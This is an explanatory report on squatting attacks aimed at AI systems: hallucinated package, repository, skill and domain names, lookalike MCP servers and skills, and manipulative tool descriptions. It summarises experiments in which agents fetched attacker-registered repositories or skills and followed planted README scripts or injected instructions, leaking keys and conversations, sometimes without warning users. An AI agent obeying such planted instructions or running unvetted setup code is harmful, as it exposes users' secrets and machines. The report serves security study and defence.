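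Their count also seems to include the error that Churilov had to correct. Of the 90 flags, 36 were for `pil` and 10 for `faiss`, the names that correct programs import after installing Pillow and faiss-cpu. The detector read import statements and translated them into package names only if PyPI had no package under the imported name, so many of the flags were probably for correct code.

Such names are still dangerous. If a program stops because it can't find PIL, a developer or an AI assistant may try to install a package of that name. The installation succeeds, but the package is not Pillow, and whoever registered it chooses what it contains.

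### Three names in the field

The best-known demonstration dates from early 2024. Lanyado, then at Lasso Security, noticed that models kept recommending a Python package called huggingface-cli. No package had that name; developers get the tool by installing huggingface_hub with an extra option. He registered the name with an empty package, which received more than 30,000 authentic downloads in three months, according to Durnas. Someone at Alibaba had copied the wrong installation command into the instructions for one of the company's public projects.

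This shows that an invented name can attract a lot of installations, about 330 a day in this case, but not that models caused them all. The tool's command is huggingface-cli, so people could easily have guessed the package name, just as people in Tschacher's experiment tried to install well-known tools by name. Others probably copied it from Alibaba's instructions without asking a model.

The blended name react-codeshift spread without anyone planning it. It first appeared in a set of 47 model-written skills for AI agents. People copied the set, and in one case translated it into Japanese, until the name was in 237 code repositories. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name in January 2026 before an attacker could. Since then it has had a couple of downloads a day, which Durnas attributes to agents following the skills' instructions. With so few downloads,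 some could equally come from scanners and other systems that fetch packages automatically.

The third case involved real malware. An attacker published a package called unused-imports, which was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February. The genuine package is eslint-plugin-unused-imports, but according to Durnas, AI assistants have recommended the shorter name. She says the package may be an intentional slopsquatting attack, but that nobody can prove the attacker's intent. Leaving out part of a name is also one of the 13 established ways to confuse human developers, so the attacker may never have consulted a model. npm now holds the name.

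### The campaign that wasn't slopsquatting

In August 2026, OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* described a wave of packages that had appeared within 48 hours and gave attackers remote control of Windows, Mac and Linux machines. The headline called this slopsquatting, but the text said only that the names "appear" to be either AI inventions or randomly generated misspellings, and it reported no test of whether any model produced them.

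The Hacker News (2026) repeated the cautious wording, but Loupia (2026) dropped it in the French headline *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* ("Almost 800 malicious npm packages exploit AI hallucinations"). Other security companies counted the packages in the same campaign without mentioning hallucination. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* lists 789 packages. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* notes that the names combined a few recurring terms with other words, and that the attacker spread the packages over many disposable accounts.

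CloudSEK, another security company, worked out what the terms meant. It found 993 packages, and at least 850 of their names matched private packages at the Russian bank T-Bank, formerly Tinkoff. Most of the other names were generic banking terms. Publishing a package under the name of a company's private one is called dependency confusion, and it succeeds only if the company's systems fetch the public package instead of the private one.

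Two details make CloudSEK's explanation convincing. Some of the names contained long internal service paths, for areas such as leasing and business payments, that nobody could plausibly guess. The malware also looked up the bank's internal package server before contacting any of the attacker's machines, apparently to check whether it was inside the bank's network. Amazon's security scanner produced a similar finding for one package, and OSV's *MAL-2026-12256* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, records that the package's name imitates an internal Tinkoff name. A second OSV entry also points to dependency confusion.

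The names were therefore almost certainly not model hallucinations. An attacker might have used a model to extend the list, but that wouldn't make it slopsquatting, which depends on the victim's model producing the name. CloudSEK found no evidence that the campaign compromised anyone. The campaign also illustrates how easily a large attack with strange-looking names can be counted as evidence of an unrelated threat.

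### Why there has been no rush

At some point in 2013, squatters were profiting from 48 percent of the simple misspellings that Agten and colleagues generated for the 500 most popular websites. By comparison, about 1 percent of invented package names have been registered, and most of those registrations may not be attacks.

The two figures measure different things. Squatters had been buying misspelled domains for more than a decade by 2013, while Churilov counted only new registrations over six months. He also found 161 names that were missing from his older lists but already belonged to packages when the models wrote them. Some of these could be early squats, although many are probably legitimate new packages that the models had learned about. Even if all of them were squats, the share would be well under 10 percent.

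The attack's newness explains little of the gap. By November 2026, more than two and a half years had passed since Lanyado's demonstration, about as long as John Zuccarini took to register nearly all of his 8,800 misspelled domains.

Low traffic explains more, but only in combination with fast removal. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an installation is worth $25 to the attacker and publishing a package costs $100 in work. At two installations a day, roughly what react-codeshift gets, the attacker would recover the cost in two days. But if the registry blocked the package after 18 minutes, as PyPI did with mlflow-ui, the attacker could expect only a fortieth of an installation, worth 63 cents. A name with as much traffic as huggingface-cli would roughly break even in those 18 minutes, but few invented names are likely to get that much.

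An attacker could try to make up for this by registering names in bulk. If each of the 2,282 names on Churilov's list got two installations a day and lasted 18 minutes, the attacker would earn about $1,400. Finding the names would cost $1,160, not counting any work on the malware, and most of them surely get fewer than two installations a day.

Attackers also have easier options. Vikas Kundu of CloudSEK describes forty npm packages that somebody published in the same month as the T-Bank campaign, using misspelled names of very popular libraries such as axios and react. In May, Microsoft (2026) reported 33 packages that used dependency confusion to collect information from developers' machines. An attacker who copies the names of a company's private packages doesn't have to wait for a model to make a mistake, because a badly configured build system may request those names every time it runs.

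Attackers can reach still more users by taking over genuine packages. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports on malware that spread through more than 400 of them in August. The packages are installed two billion times a month, though not every installation would have fetched an infected version. An attacker who can reach that many installations has little reason to collect names that a model writes once in 7,700 responses.

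Intent is hard to prove, so no one can say how many of the 25 registrations were slopsquatting, but the number can't exceed 25, which limits how much this uncertainty matters. There could also be hidden attacks on names outside Churilov's list, such as names that arise only in specialised work or in languages other than Python and JavaScript.

The prediction of a rush has therefore failed so far, mainly because it assumed that repeatable errors would bring enough visitors to each name. Copying is the most plausible way for this to change. A model may write a wrong name only rarely, but once the name is in a popular project's instructions, everyone who follows them will try to install it. Attackers can also get around fast removal by publishing a harmless package and adding the malware later, as 13 percent of the npm attackers in ConfuGuard's sample did. The 22 packages that Churilov left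 unopened could include some packages of this kind.

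## What happens when an agent looks up a repository, skill or website by itself?

When a user gives an agent only the name of a project, the agent has to supply the rest of the address. Models usually get the address wrong for new projects unless they search the web first. An attacker can register some of these wrong addresses in advance, and researchers have used this method to take control of their own test machines. However, the victim in the clearest known attack on the public was a person who followed a link from an AI search engine, not an agent working alone.

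### From a short name to a command

A repository is a project's collection of files on a site such as GitHub, and cloning it means copying it to another machine. A user might tell a coding agent to clone a project and give only its name. That name isn't enough to identify the repository, because different GitHub accounts can have projects with the same name. A full address contains both the owner's account name and the project's name.

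People tend to remember a project's name but forget its owner's, which is often a personal username. The agent must either look up the owner or have the model generate the name from memory, much as it generates a package name, by predicting likely text. The agent then runs a command containing that name. GitHub returns an error if the address doesn't exist, but if an attacker has registered it, the files arrive as they would from the real project.

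Cloning a repository doesn't run its code, whereas installing a package may. The danger comes when the agent opens the README, which explains how to set up the project. Its text becomes part of the model's input, and if the README recommends a setup script, the agent may run that script with access to the user's files and keys.

Someone who clones a project by hand usually copies the address from the project's page, which shows the owner's name. An agent can clone the project without anyone visiting that page. Some agents ask for permission before they run a command, but a user who never knew the owner's name can't tell when the command contains the wrong one.

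### New projects and old ones

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, measured how often models name the wrong owner of a repository. They asked six models for the command to clone each of 15 projects and repeated every request 100 times. Ten projects dated from 2025 and had appeared on GitHub's trending list, and the other five dated from 2013 to 2018. The models had no search tool in this test.

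| Model | Wrong owner, recent projects | Wrong owner, old projects |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72.3% | 0% |
| Average | 92.4% | 0.9% |

In 53 of the 60 combinations of a model and a recent project, the model never named the right owner in 100 attempts.

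The researchers attribute the gap to the models' training data, which included the old projects but ended before most of the recent ones appeared. That is probably the main reason, but the old projects were also far more famous. Each had more than 180,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, while most of the recent ones had fewer than 30,000. The models might do as badly on an old project that few people discuss as on a new one.

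Another of their tests, on a project from September 2024 that makes Apple's AirPods work with other companies' devices, supports this doubt. The six models almost never named the project's owner, although it came out well before the training cutoffs of at least some of them. Their success probably depends on how often the project's name appears with the owner's in the training text. Models can also sometimes guess correctly. Three of them named the right owner of one project from the second half of 2025 in 35 to 77 percent of queries, perhaps because that owner gives its projects similar names.

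### Which wrong addresses an attacker could use

Only some of these errors would help an attacker. In 27 percent of the queries about recent projects, the model named an owner that did not exist on GitHub, so anyone could have registered that name. Most of the other wrong answers named an existing account, such as Microsoft's or Anthropic's, which an attacker would first have to break into. The headline figure of 92.4 percent is more than three times the share an attacker could have exploited just by registering a name.

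The exploitable errors were easy to predict, because models often used the project's name as the owner's name too. For five of the ten recent projects, the most common answer across the six models was an unregistered address of this kind, which made up 23 to 35 percent of all answers about the project. For two of those projects, all six models produced the same unregistered address.

### Searching first

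Many coding assistants can search the web, and Spira and colleagues tested how much this helps. Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched the web in only about 15 percent of 500 requests to clone recent projects. It gave the right address in 11 percent of cases and named an unregistered owner in 26 percent. In another 43 percent it gave no usable address.

Cursor CLI, a rival assistant that can run models from several companies, did much better with most models. Four models searched in 59 to 99 percent of runs and gave a wrong address in 1.5 to 8 percent of their answers. Claude Opus 4.5 made no mistakes in 155 usable answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in only 31 percent of runs and had an average error rate of 71.5 percent.

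The researchers then ran Cursor CLI another 1,500 times with three models and five recent projects, and it produced a usable address in 1,381 runs. The address was right in 877 of the 939 runs with a web search (93.4 percent), but in only 4 of the 442 without one (0.9 percent). The models chose when to search, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but it is hard to see what besides searching could explain such a large difference. Most of the 62 errors that followed a search seem to involve a single project whose name resembles others.

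The 99.1 percent applies only to recent projects. For a famous old one, the model's memory is usually good enough.

Small changes in wording determined whether a model searched. The table shows how often Cursor CLI gave a wrong address for the AirPods project, with 20 runs for each combination.

| Request | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone the project | 6% | 100% | 6% |
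| What's the command for cloning it? | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Print a command to clone it | 90% | 20% | 100% |

Asking for a command is safer than giving an order with one model and far more dangerous with another, and a user has no reason to expect this.

Changes to the assistant's software can matter as much as changes to the model. With Gemini 3 Flash, the January 2026 version of Cursor CLI gave a wrong address in 65 to 75 percent of runs. The April version, using the same model, nearly always searched when told to clone the project, and only one of its 18 usable answers was wrong. It still failed 90 percent of the time when asked to print the command.

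That comparison is the closest thing to a rerun. The newest models in any of these experiments date from early 2026, and nobody seems to have published results from the same tests on their successors. The rates may well have changed, especially for assistants that now search by default.

### Skills with two names

An agent has a similar problem when a user asks it to install a skill. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can run commands on its user's machine, gets skills from a registry called ClawHub, which listed more than 56,000. Each skill has a display name for people and a unique name for installation, and the two can differ a lot. Users normally give the display name, so the assistant has to work out the unique one.

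Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 trials (91 percent), it chose a name that had been free until the researchers registered it for the study. It chose the right name in the other 13. The researchers had picked skills that were likely to cause mistakes. Seven had a word in their names that assistants tend to drop, and seven had an installation name unlike the display name. OpenClaw would probably make far fewer mistakes on a random sample of ClawHub skills.

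These errors can affect well-established skills. The second most downloaded skill on ClawHub has a name that begins with the word "skill". The researchers asked OpenClaw to install it 40 times, using four models, and it never chose the right name. In 38 trials it dropped the first word, which gave the same unregistered name each time.

ClawHub's own instructions seem to cause much of this. The registry's installation guide for assistants repeats the word "skill" so often that models may treat it as filler. The researchers gave the guide to six chat models and asked for the installation command, and the models dropped the word in 48 of 60 answers. When the researchers replaced "skill" with another word throughout the guide, the models made the same mistake in 17 of 60 answers. Ten of those 17 came from Claude Opus 4.6, which made the mistake every time with both versions.

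Language caused further errors. Three of the 14 skills had Chinese documentation, and ClawHub searches for their English display names did not return the real skills in the top ten results. OpenClaw chose the wrong name in all 30 trials with these skills.

A web search helps less with skills than with repositories. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent 15,000 requests for skills to 12 combinations of models and assistants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a search tool and instructions to check each name, but 49 percent of the distinct names it recommended matched no skill the researchers could find. A model might invent a name that describes a task, such as editing text, and then take the many search results about that task as confirmation that the skill exists. A search for a repository usually finds the project's page, which contains the exact address.

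Newer training data didn't solve the problem either. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model in the study whose training data extended past the launch of the skills standard in December 2025. It had no search tool, and 37 percent of the distinct names it gave were invented.

These percentages may be too high. The counts for the 12 combinations add up to about 18,300 invented names, but the same paper's analysis of which names the combinations shared starts from only 6,212. The paper does not explain the difference.

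### From a wrong address to a hijacked machine

A wrong address does harm only when the agent acts on what it finds there. To test the whole sequence, Spira and colleagues registered the most common wrong address for the AirPods project. In some trials, the README led the agent to a script that looked for secret keys and sent them to the researchers. In others, the files contained instructions for the agent to use its own tools, for instance to send out a summary of its conversation with the user. The keys were fake and the machines belonged to the researchers.

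| Assistant | Model | Attack | Fetched the wrong repository | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Script | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Cursor | GPT-5.2 Codex | Agent's own tools | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | Script | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | Script | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | Agent's own tools | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
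| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | Script | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | Script | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | Script | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

With only 20 trials, the success rates are rough. Four successes are compatible with a true rate of 6 to 44 percent, and 13 successes with a true rate of 41 to 85 percent. The table is stronger evidence that the attack works on all six products than that any one product is the safest.

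The target was also unusually favourable to the attacker. When asked directly, four of the six models from the earlier test gave this same wrong address in 76 to 87 percent of their answers. For most trending projects, no single unregistered address came up that often.

Some assistants read the README on their own after cloning a repository. Others read it only after the user asked an innocent question, such as how to run the project. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested coding agents in 20 real repositories to which the researchers had added attacks, and the success rate varied by a factor of up to 4.5 depending on the kind of task the user requested. When users asked the agents to run a project's tests, attacks often succeeded and the agents seldom warned anyone.

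The skill attacks succeeded more often, though the researchers ran only ten trials for each combination. OpenClaw and two related assistants installed the wrong skill in eight to ten of those trials. To avoid endangering the public, Spira and colleagues tested the malicious version separately on their own machine. Once installed, it made the agent leak its conversations every time. It also gave the researchers control of the machine in all ten trials with each Claude model, but in only four of ten with GPT-5.4 Codex, which inspected the skill's code and sometimes refused to run it. Because the malicious skill was never on ClawHub, the experiment doesn't show whether the registry's malware checks would have stopped it.

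### How model errors differ from typing errors

In the formula for a squatter's profit, p is the share of requests that go to the lookalike. For domains, p was small and varied little among well-known sites, so a squatter could expect more mistakes on sites with more traffic. For repositories, p can be close to zero for an old project and very large for a new one.

Suppose agents without a search tool receive 100,000 requests a month to clone a famous old project and 5,000 to clone a new one. At the rates Spira and colleagues measured, the agents would produce 900 wrong addresses for the old project and 4,620 for the new one, about 1,350 of which would name an unregistered owner. If people typed the names themselves and one in 10,000 made a typo, the old project would lose ten visitors and the new one most likely none. On these invented request numbers, an attacker would do better to watch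 GitHub's trending list than its list of all-time favourites.

A wrong repository address is probably also useful to an attacker for less time than a misspelled domain. People keep making the same typing errors for as long as a website is popular, so a misspelled domain can earn money for years. A wrong repository address should lose its value once newer models have learned the right owner or the assistant starts to search. The attacker then needs another new project, but new ones appear on GitHub every day.

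Models' errors can also be far more concentrated than typing errors, which scatter visitors across many misspellings. In 12 of the 60 combinations of a model and a recent project, a single address made up at least 90 percent of the answers. Models from different companies sometimes invent the same address, so one registration could catch users of all those models. Such overlap is less common among skills. Yuan and colleagues found that 93 percent of invented skill names each appeared in only one of their 12 combinations.

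A filter that looks for misspellings would miss most of these errors. In a wrong repository address, the project's name may be spelled correctly while the owner's name is wrong. Half of the invented skill names were at least six edits from any real skill name in the researchers' catalogue, and only 9 percent were close enough to look like ordinary typos.

### Invented web addresses

Models also make up web addresses. *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* (Rashid, 2025) describes a test in which the security company Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands. The prompts used everyday wording, such as a request from someone who had lost a bookmark. Of the 97 different domains in the answers, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

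The share of users who would have received a wrong address was probably lower than a third, because Netcraft counted each domain once, however often it came up, and right answers probably came up more often than wrong ones. Rashid also reports that credit unions, regional banks and other smaller brands did worse than global ones, but gives no figures. That fits the repository results, since the training text would mention smaller brands less often.

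*Phantom Squatting* describes a much larger test by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The team sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small models released in April and June 2025. The models produced 2.1 million different web addresses, 37 percent of which did not work. Unit 42 reports that the addresses contained about 250,000 unregistered domains that an attacker could buy.

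The report's breakdown contradicts that total. Only about 87,630 of the addresses had an unregistered domain, while the rest combined a registered domain with an invented page or subdomain. Those 87,630 can't contain 250,000 different unregistered domains, so the true number should be 87,630 at most, or about 96 per brand.

Neither figure measures how often ordinary users would meet such a domain. Unit 42 designed its prompts to exploit known weaknesses of models, such as their tendency to accept a false premise. Many were requests for technical pages that the brand may never have had. If the page doesn't exist, a model that tries to provide it anyway has to invent something.

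About 0.6 percent of the 2.1 million addresses the models produced led to sites that security systems had flagged as malicious, mostly for spreading malware.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Unit 42 argues that attackers are already exploiting domains that models invent, and gives six examples. In five of them, somebody registered the domain 23 to 51 days after the models had produced it. One of these domains hosted a copy of a postal service's online marketplace that stole payment details, and another offered a malicious phone app.

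These cases show that models can predict some of the names that criminals will choose, but not that the criminals got the names from a model. Several of the domains added a word such as "login" or "business" to a brand name, as squatters did long before language models existed. In the sixth case, the attacker had registered the domain 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it. The report has no comparison group of equally plausible names that the models did not produce, and it identifies no victim whom an AI system sent to any of the six sites.

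There is better evidence that AI search engines have sent people to existing fakes. Rashid reports that Perplexity, one such engine, answered a question about the login page of Wells Fargo, a bank, with a link to an imitation. The model had found a page that existed and wrongly presented it as the bank's.

Huntress' *Malware, from the Outside!* documents an infection that began in the same way. OpenClaw became famous in January 2026 and changed its name twice within a few days. In early February, an attacker put a fake Windows installer for it on GitHub. Somebody searched for OpenClaw on Bing, and Bing's AI answer linked to the fake. They ran the installer, which delivered several password-stealing programs. Huntress, the security company that handled the case, reported the repository, and GitHub removed it within eight hours. Another copy appeared the next day.

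The target was the kind of new, suddenly popular project that the experiments suggest is most at risk. But the victim was a person, and Bing's answer came from a search rather than a model's memory. An agent that always searches first would avoid most repository owners that a model makes up, but it could still choose a fake that ranks well in the results.

None of these reports describes a real attack in which an agent guessed the wrong owner and fetched malicious files. Hidden instructions for agents also seem to be rare on GitHub. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found 43 attacks in comments, bug reports and proposed code changes, or about one in 3.3 million items, and only four in README files. The search covered only hidden text, so it would have missed a README that openly recommends a malicious script, like the one in the AirPods experiment.

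Low traffic helps explain why attackers have shown little interest in invented package names, but it explains less here. A trending project may attract thousands of requests in a week, and a large share could go to one wrong address. Attackers may have held back because more assistants now search first, or because fake installers already bring them enough human victims. Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed, since a user who gets a working copy of the right project has little reason to check who owns it.

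## Can a lookalike tool get an agent to choose it?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, a flattering description was often enough to make an agent choose one tool over an equivalent one. In the attacks found outside the laboratory, attackers instead copied a genuine tool, or its publisher's name, and waited for the copy to spread. Typosquatting is a good model for those attacks but a poor one for the experiments, which look more like attempts to manipulate search rankings.

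### From a request to a tool call

MCP servers supply the names and descriptions from which a model picks a tool, along with a list of the values each tool needs. The program that runs the agent, called the host, collects them from every connected server. If a user asks the agent to email a colleague and the model picks a tool from the wrong server, the host sends the recipient and the text to that server, and its owner then has the message.

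Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, studied four hosts (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline) and found that these hosts mostly carry out whatever the model returns. By default, a host asks the user to confirm each call, but users can turn this off. Three of the four show only a summary of the call, so a user may see that an email went out but not where it went.

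A lookalike can enter this process at three points, only the first of which is typosquatting in the original sense. A person may install the wrong server, two installed servers may offer tools with the same name, or the model may choose a tool because of its description.

### Installing the wrong server

Many developers publish MCP servers on npm and usually name them by adding "mcp" or "server" to a product's name. The server for Firecrawl, a service that extracts text from web pages, is called firecrawl-mcp. There is no rule for which word to add or where to put it, so someone who knows only the product's name has to guess the server's name.

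Li and Gao collected 67,057 listings from six registries in mid-2025. On npm they found 408 groups of packages that shared a base name and differed only in these additions. In 80.6 percent of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Li and Gao call the abuse of this convention affix-squatting. It is a form of combosquatting, and they distinguish it from typosquatting because it doesn't depend on a misspelling.

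The 80.6 percent shows how often users could confuse two developers' packages. It doesn't measure attacks, because Li and Gao did not test the packages in these groups for malice, and several developers may have honestly written connectors for the same product. The figure still matters because someone looking for an MCP server expects an extra word in the name and doesn't know which one is right, whereas on the web added words catch few people unless the squatter sends them a link.

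Sometimes an attacker could take over the correct address instead. Four of the registries list only links, nearly all of them to GitHub. Li and Gao found 1,379 dead links, and in 212 cases the owner's account was gone and its name was free to register. Another 304 listings pointed to an old account name that the developer had given up and that anyone could claim. Whoever registered one of these names would receive the visitors who followed the registry's link, like the buyer of an expired domain.

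The best-known fake MCP server used its target's exact name. Postmark, a service that companies use to send email from their software, had published its own MCP server on GitHub but not on npm. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that a stranger had put a copy on npm. The first 15 versions worked properly, but the 16th began secretly sending the attacker a copy of every email.

Koi Security put the downloads at about 1,500 a week and estimated that 300 organisations were using the package. This assumes that one download in five led to active use, each by a different organisation. The true number is probably lower, since automated systems account for many downloads of any package. But the server copied every message sent through it without users making any further mistake, while a misspelled email domain receives only the messages that people misaddress.

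### Borrowed publishers and copied skills

A publisher's name can help users avoid such copies only if the registry checks it. On ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw assistant, a plugin (an add-on that can run code) may have a name that begins with a scope identifying its owner. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold Security found 23 plugins that used two official-looking scopes but belonged to unrelated accounts, or 4 percent of the 557 plugins with a scope. According to Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps*, ClawHub had not reserved the official scopes for every package already published.

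Manifold read all 23 plugins and found no malicious code. Some publishers may have mistaken the scope for a label meaning "works with OpenClaw". Manifold reported the plugins to ClawHub on 17 June 2026, and HEAL Security reports that the registry had unlisted all 23 by 19 June and added a dispute procedure. The case is evidence of a weakness an attacker could have used, but not of harm.

ClawHub had already hosted a more traditional imitation. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a malicious skill from February 2026 that posed as the registry's own command-line program. ClawHub removed it within about a day of its discovery, but a variant under a slightly different name had nearly 100 installations.

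Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports a far larger number. In July 2026, an attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to a GitHub organisation with a similar name. Copies of Paperclip's skills appeared on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel, on 5 July. They were harmless until 11 July, when the attacker added setup instructions for agents to download and run a program that steals passwords and keys. That day, the registry's list of trending skills showed 46,600 installations across six of the copies. By 2 August, when Vercel and GitHub removed them, the total was above 1.7 million.

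The number of victims is unknown but must be much smaller than the total of 1.7 million installations. The registry counts installations rather than users, and the total adds up the counts for several related skills. Individual skills showed nearly 300,000 each, which is consistent with people usually installing the whole family together, so the family may have been installed closer to 300,000 times. The harmful command was also in a secondary file that an agent would open only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. The evidence therefore doesn't support TechRadar's headline, *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, although the article itself explains that the installations are not unique users.

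The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI containing similar malware. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the malicious skills stayed online for about three weeks. One case can't establish a general rule, but the comparison is unusually close because the packages and skills had the same purpose and appeared in the same month. The skills probably lasted longer partly because their attack began with a few lines of written instructions, which a scanner designed for program code could easily miss.

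TechRadar adds that Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of reserved, empty package names. If attackers are holding those names for later use, as Zenity believes, the practice would resemble bulk domain registration much more closely than anything seen so far with names invented by models.

### Two tools with the same name

Developers also name the individual tools on their servers, and obvious names such as send_email recur. Li and Gao tested what happens when a user has connected two servers that offer tools with the same name. Cursor put the server's name in front of each tool's name, so the model could distinguish the tools and select one. But Cursor then ignored the prefix and always called the tool that came first in its list. The other three hosts did not have this bug.

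This fault would be awkward to exploit. Cursor's list followed the order of the servers in the user's settings file, where a new server probably tends to go at the end, so Cursor would usually choose the older tool. Cursor's maker classified the behaviour as a functional problem. An update could remove it completely, which isn't possible with typing errors.

A malicious server may not need the model to choose its tools. Because the model reads every description before it acts, text in one description can change how it uses another tool. Li and Gao wrote a description that made the model send email to the wrong recipient through the genuine email tool. The attack worked with most combinations of host and model, although they ran each only five times. This is a form of prompt injection. Domain squatting has no equivalent, because a misspelled site can't affect people who reach the real one.

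### Winning on the description

Models favour some tools over others that do the same job, even when nobody is trying to manipulate the choice. *BiasBusters* (2025) found this in several models, which also favoured some positions in the list. Rewording the general instructions changed which tools a model favoured but did not remove the bias. A fair test of manipulation therefore needs to measure how often the model would choose the same tool without manipulation.

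Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPXKIT*, tested misleading descriptions against four existing tools, with ten runs for each combination. When the description said the original tool was out of date, the agent chose the new one in 80 to 100 percent of runs, or 35 of 40 in total. When the description only claimed that the new tool was the best option, the agent chose it in 50 to 90 percent of runs, or 29 of 40. The results table has no plain description for comparison, but an agent picking at random between two tools would choose the new one half the time. By that measure, the false claim about the original clearly worked, but the weakest result for claiming to be the best only matched random choice.

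Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, ran a better-controlled experiment. In each trial, one of two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-5.4-mini, received a request and two tools and had to call one of the tools. In the main test, the two tool descriptions differed only in whether they contained praise, and each pair appeared in both orders to cancel out any effect of position. The design implies 440 trials per condition for nano, across 11 kinds of task, and 120 for mini, across three.

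Four phrases of praise together raised a tool's share of selections by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. Without praise, each tool would be chosen about half the time, so the praised tool was chosen more than nine times in ten. None of the phrases made a checkable claim. A checkable fact, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped about as much as a single superlative.

Position had an even larger effect. When the two descriptions were identical, both models chose the first tool about 86 percent of the time. Other models may favour the second, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in an earlier, exploratory experiment. Of the five models in that experiment, Sonnet chose the promotional description over a neutral one least often, in 68 percent of trials, compared with 95 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The promotional texts were also longer and hinted at extra abilities, so these figures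 don't isolate the effect of praise.

Neither small model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, even when its description praised it. Both did worse when a tool's numeric limit was too low. On those tasks, praise raised how often nano chose the inadequate tool from 16 to 51 percent of trials, and mini from 0 to 21 percent. On a task with a 300 MB file, nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit in half the trials without praise and 80 percent with it. When the limits appeared in separate labelled fields with no sales text, nano chose the right tool in 88 percent of trials, up from 49 percent with praise in ordinary prose. But labelled fields wouldn't stop an attacker who had copied a working tool, because the copy could do the job.

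Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) tested such copies in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*. They started from 100 popular ClawHub skills and changed only the descriptions, so each copy did exactly what the original did. Across four models, agents chose the reworded copy in 77.6 percent of paired trials on average, compared with the 50 percent expected if wording made no difference. Their result supports Wang's in a more realistic setting, with descriptions that real developers wrote.

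### Getting into the search results

A model can choose only from the tools it is given. ClawHub had about 64,000 skills in May 2026, so an agent looking for one there depends on the registry's search for a short list. Registries often use embeddings to rank skills by how close their text is in meaning to the query.

Saha and colleagues used a program to find about 20 words or word fragments that would improve this match, and added them to each skill's file. When they tuned the text using scores from the same embedding model that ranked the results, 56 percent of the altered skills reached the top three and 80 percent reached the top ten. Each altered skill competed against the 20 popular skills from which the altered ones were made, so an average unaltered skill would reach the top three about 15 percent of the time and the top ten about half the time. When they tuned the text on a different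 embedding model, only 14 to 24 percent reached the top three. An attacker therefore gains much more by knowing which embedding model the registry uses.

ClawHub also takes popularity into account. Saha and colleagues approximated its ranking with this score:

score = word match + meaning match + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

Suppose a skill's meaning match is 0.40. The added text improved the match by about 16 percent on average, which would raise it to roughly 0.47. If the logarithm is natural, that gain would offset a rival's lead of about 2.3 to 1 in downloads. Going from 579 downloads, the average on ClawHub, to 10,000 would add 0.23, more than three times as much. Faking downloads could therefore be more effective than rewriting the text. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a flaw that let an attacker manipulate ClawHub's download counts and bring a skill to first place.

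These results don't give the success rate of a complete attack. The 80 percent that reached the top ten can't simply be multiplied by the 77.6 percent that won the paired choice, because a skill in the top ten has nine rivals rather than one. *MetaCascade* (2026) is stricter and counts an attack as successful only if the same malicious skill reaches the list of candidates and the agent then selects it.

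### Misspelling or search ranking?

A typosquatter wants traffic intended for somebody else's address. A user who asks an agent to send an email may not have a particular tool in mind, and then spelling matters little because the attacker isn't diverting a request meant for another name. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a tool for creating a support "incident" that takes work from a genuine tool for creating a support "ticket". The words look different, but either tool would be a sensible match for the request.

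Manipulation of search rankings is a closer precedent, because it can also bring a website visitors who weren't looking for a different site.

| | Misspelled domain | Manipulated search ranking | Manipulated tool choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | A particular site | A good page on a subject | Often any tool that can do the task |
| Requests the attacker can win | Those with a typing error | Any search on the subject | Any task of that kind |
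| What the attacker changes | Spelling | Text and signs of popularity | Description and signs of popularity |
| Who can notice before any harm | The visitor | The visitor | Often nobody |

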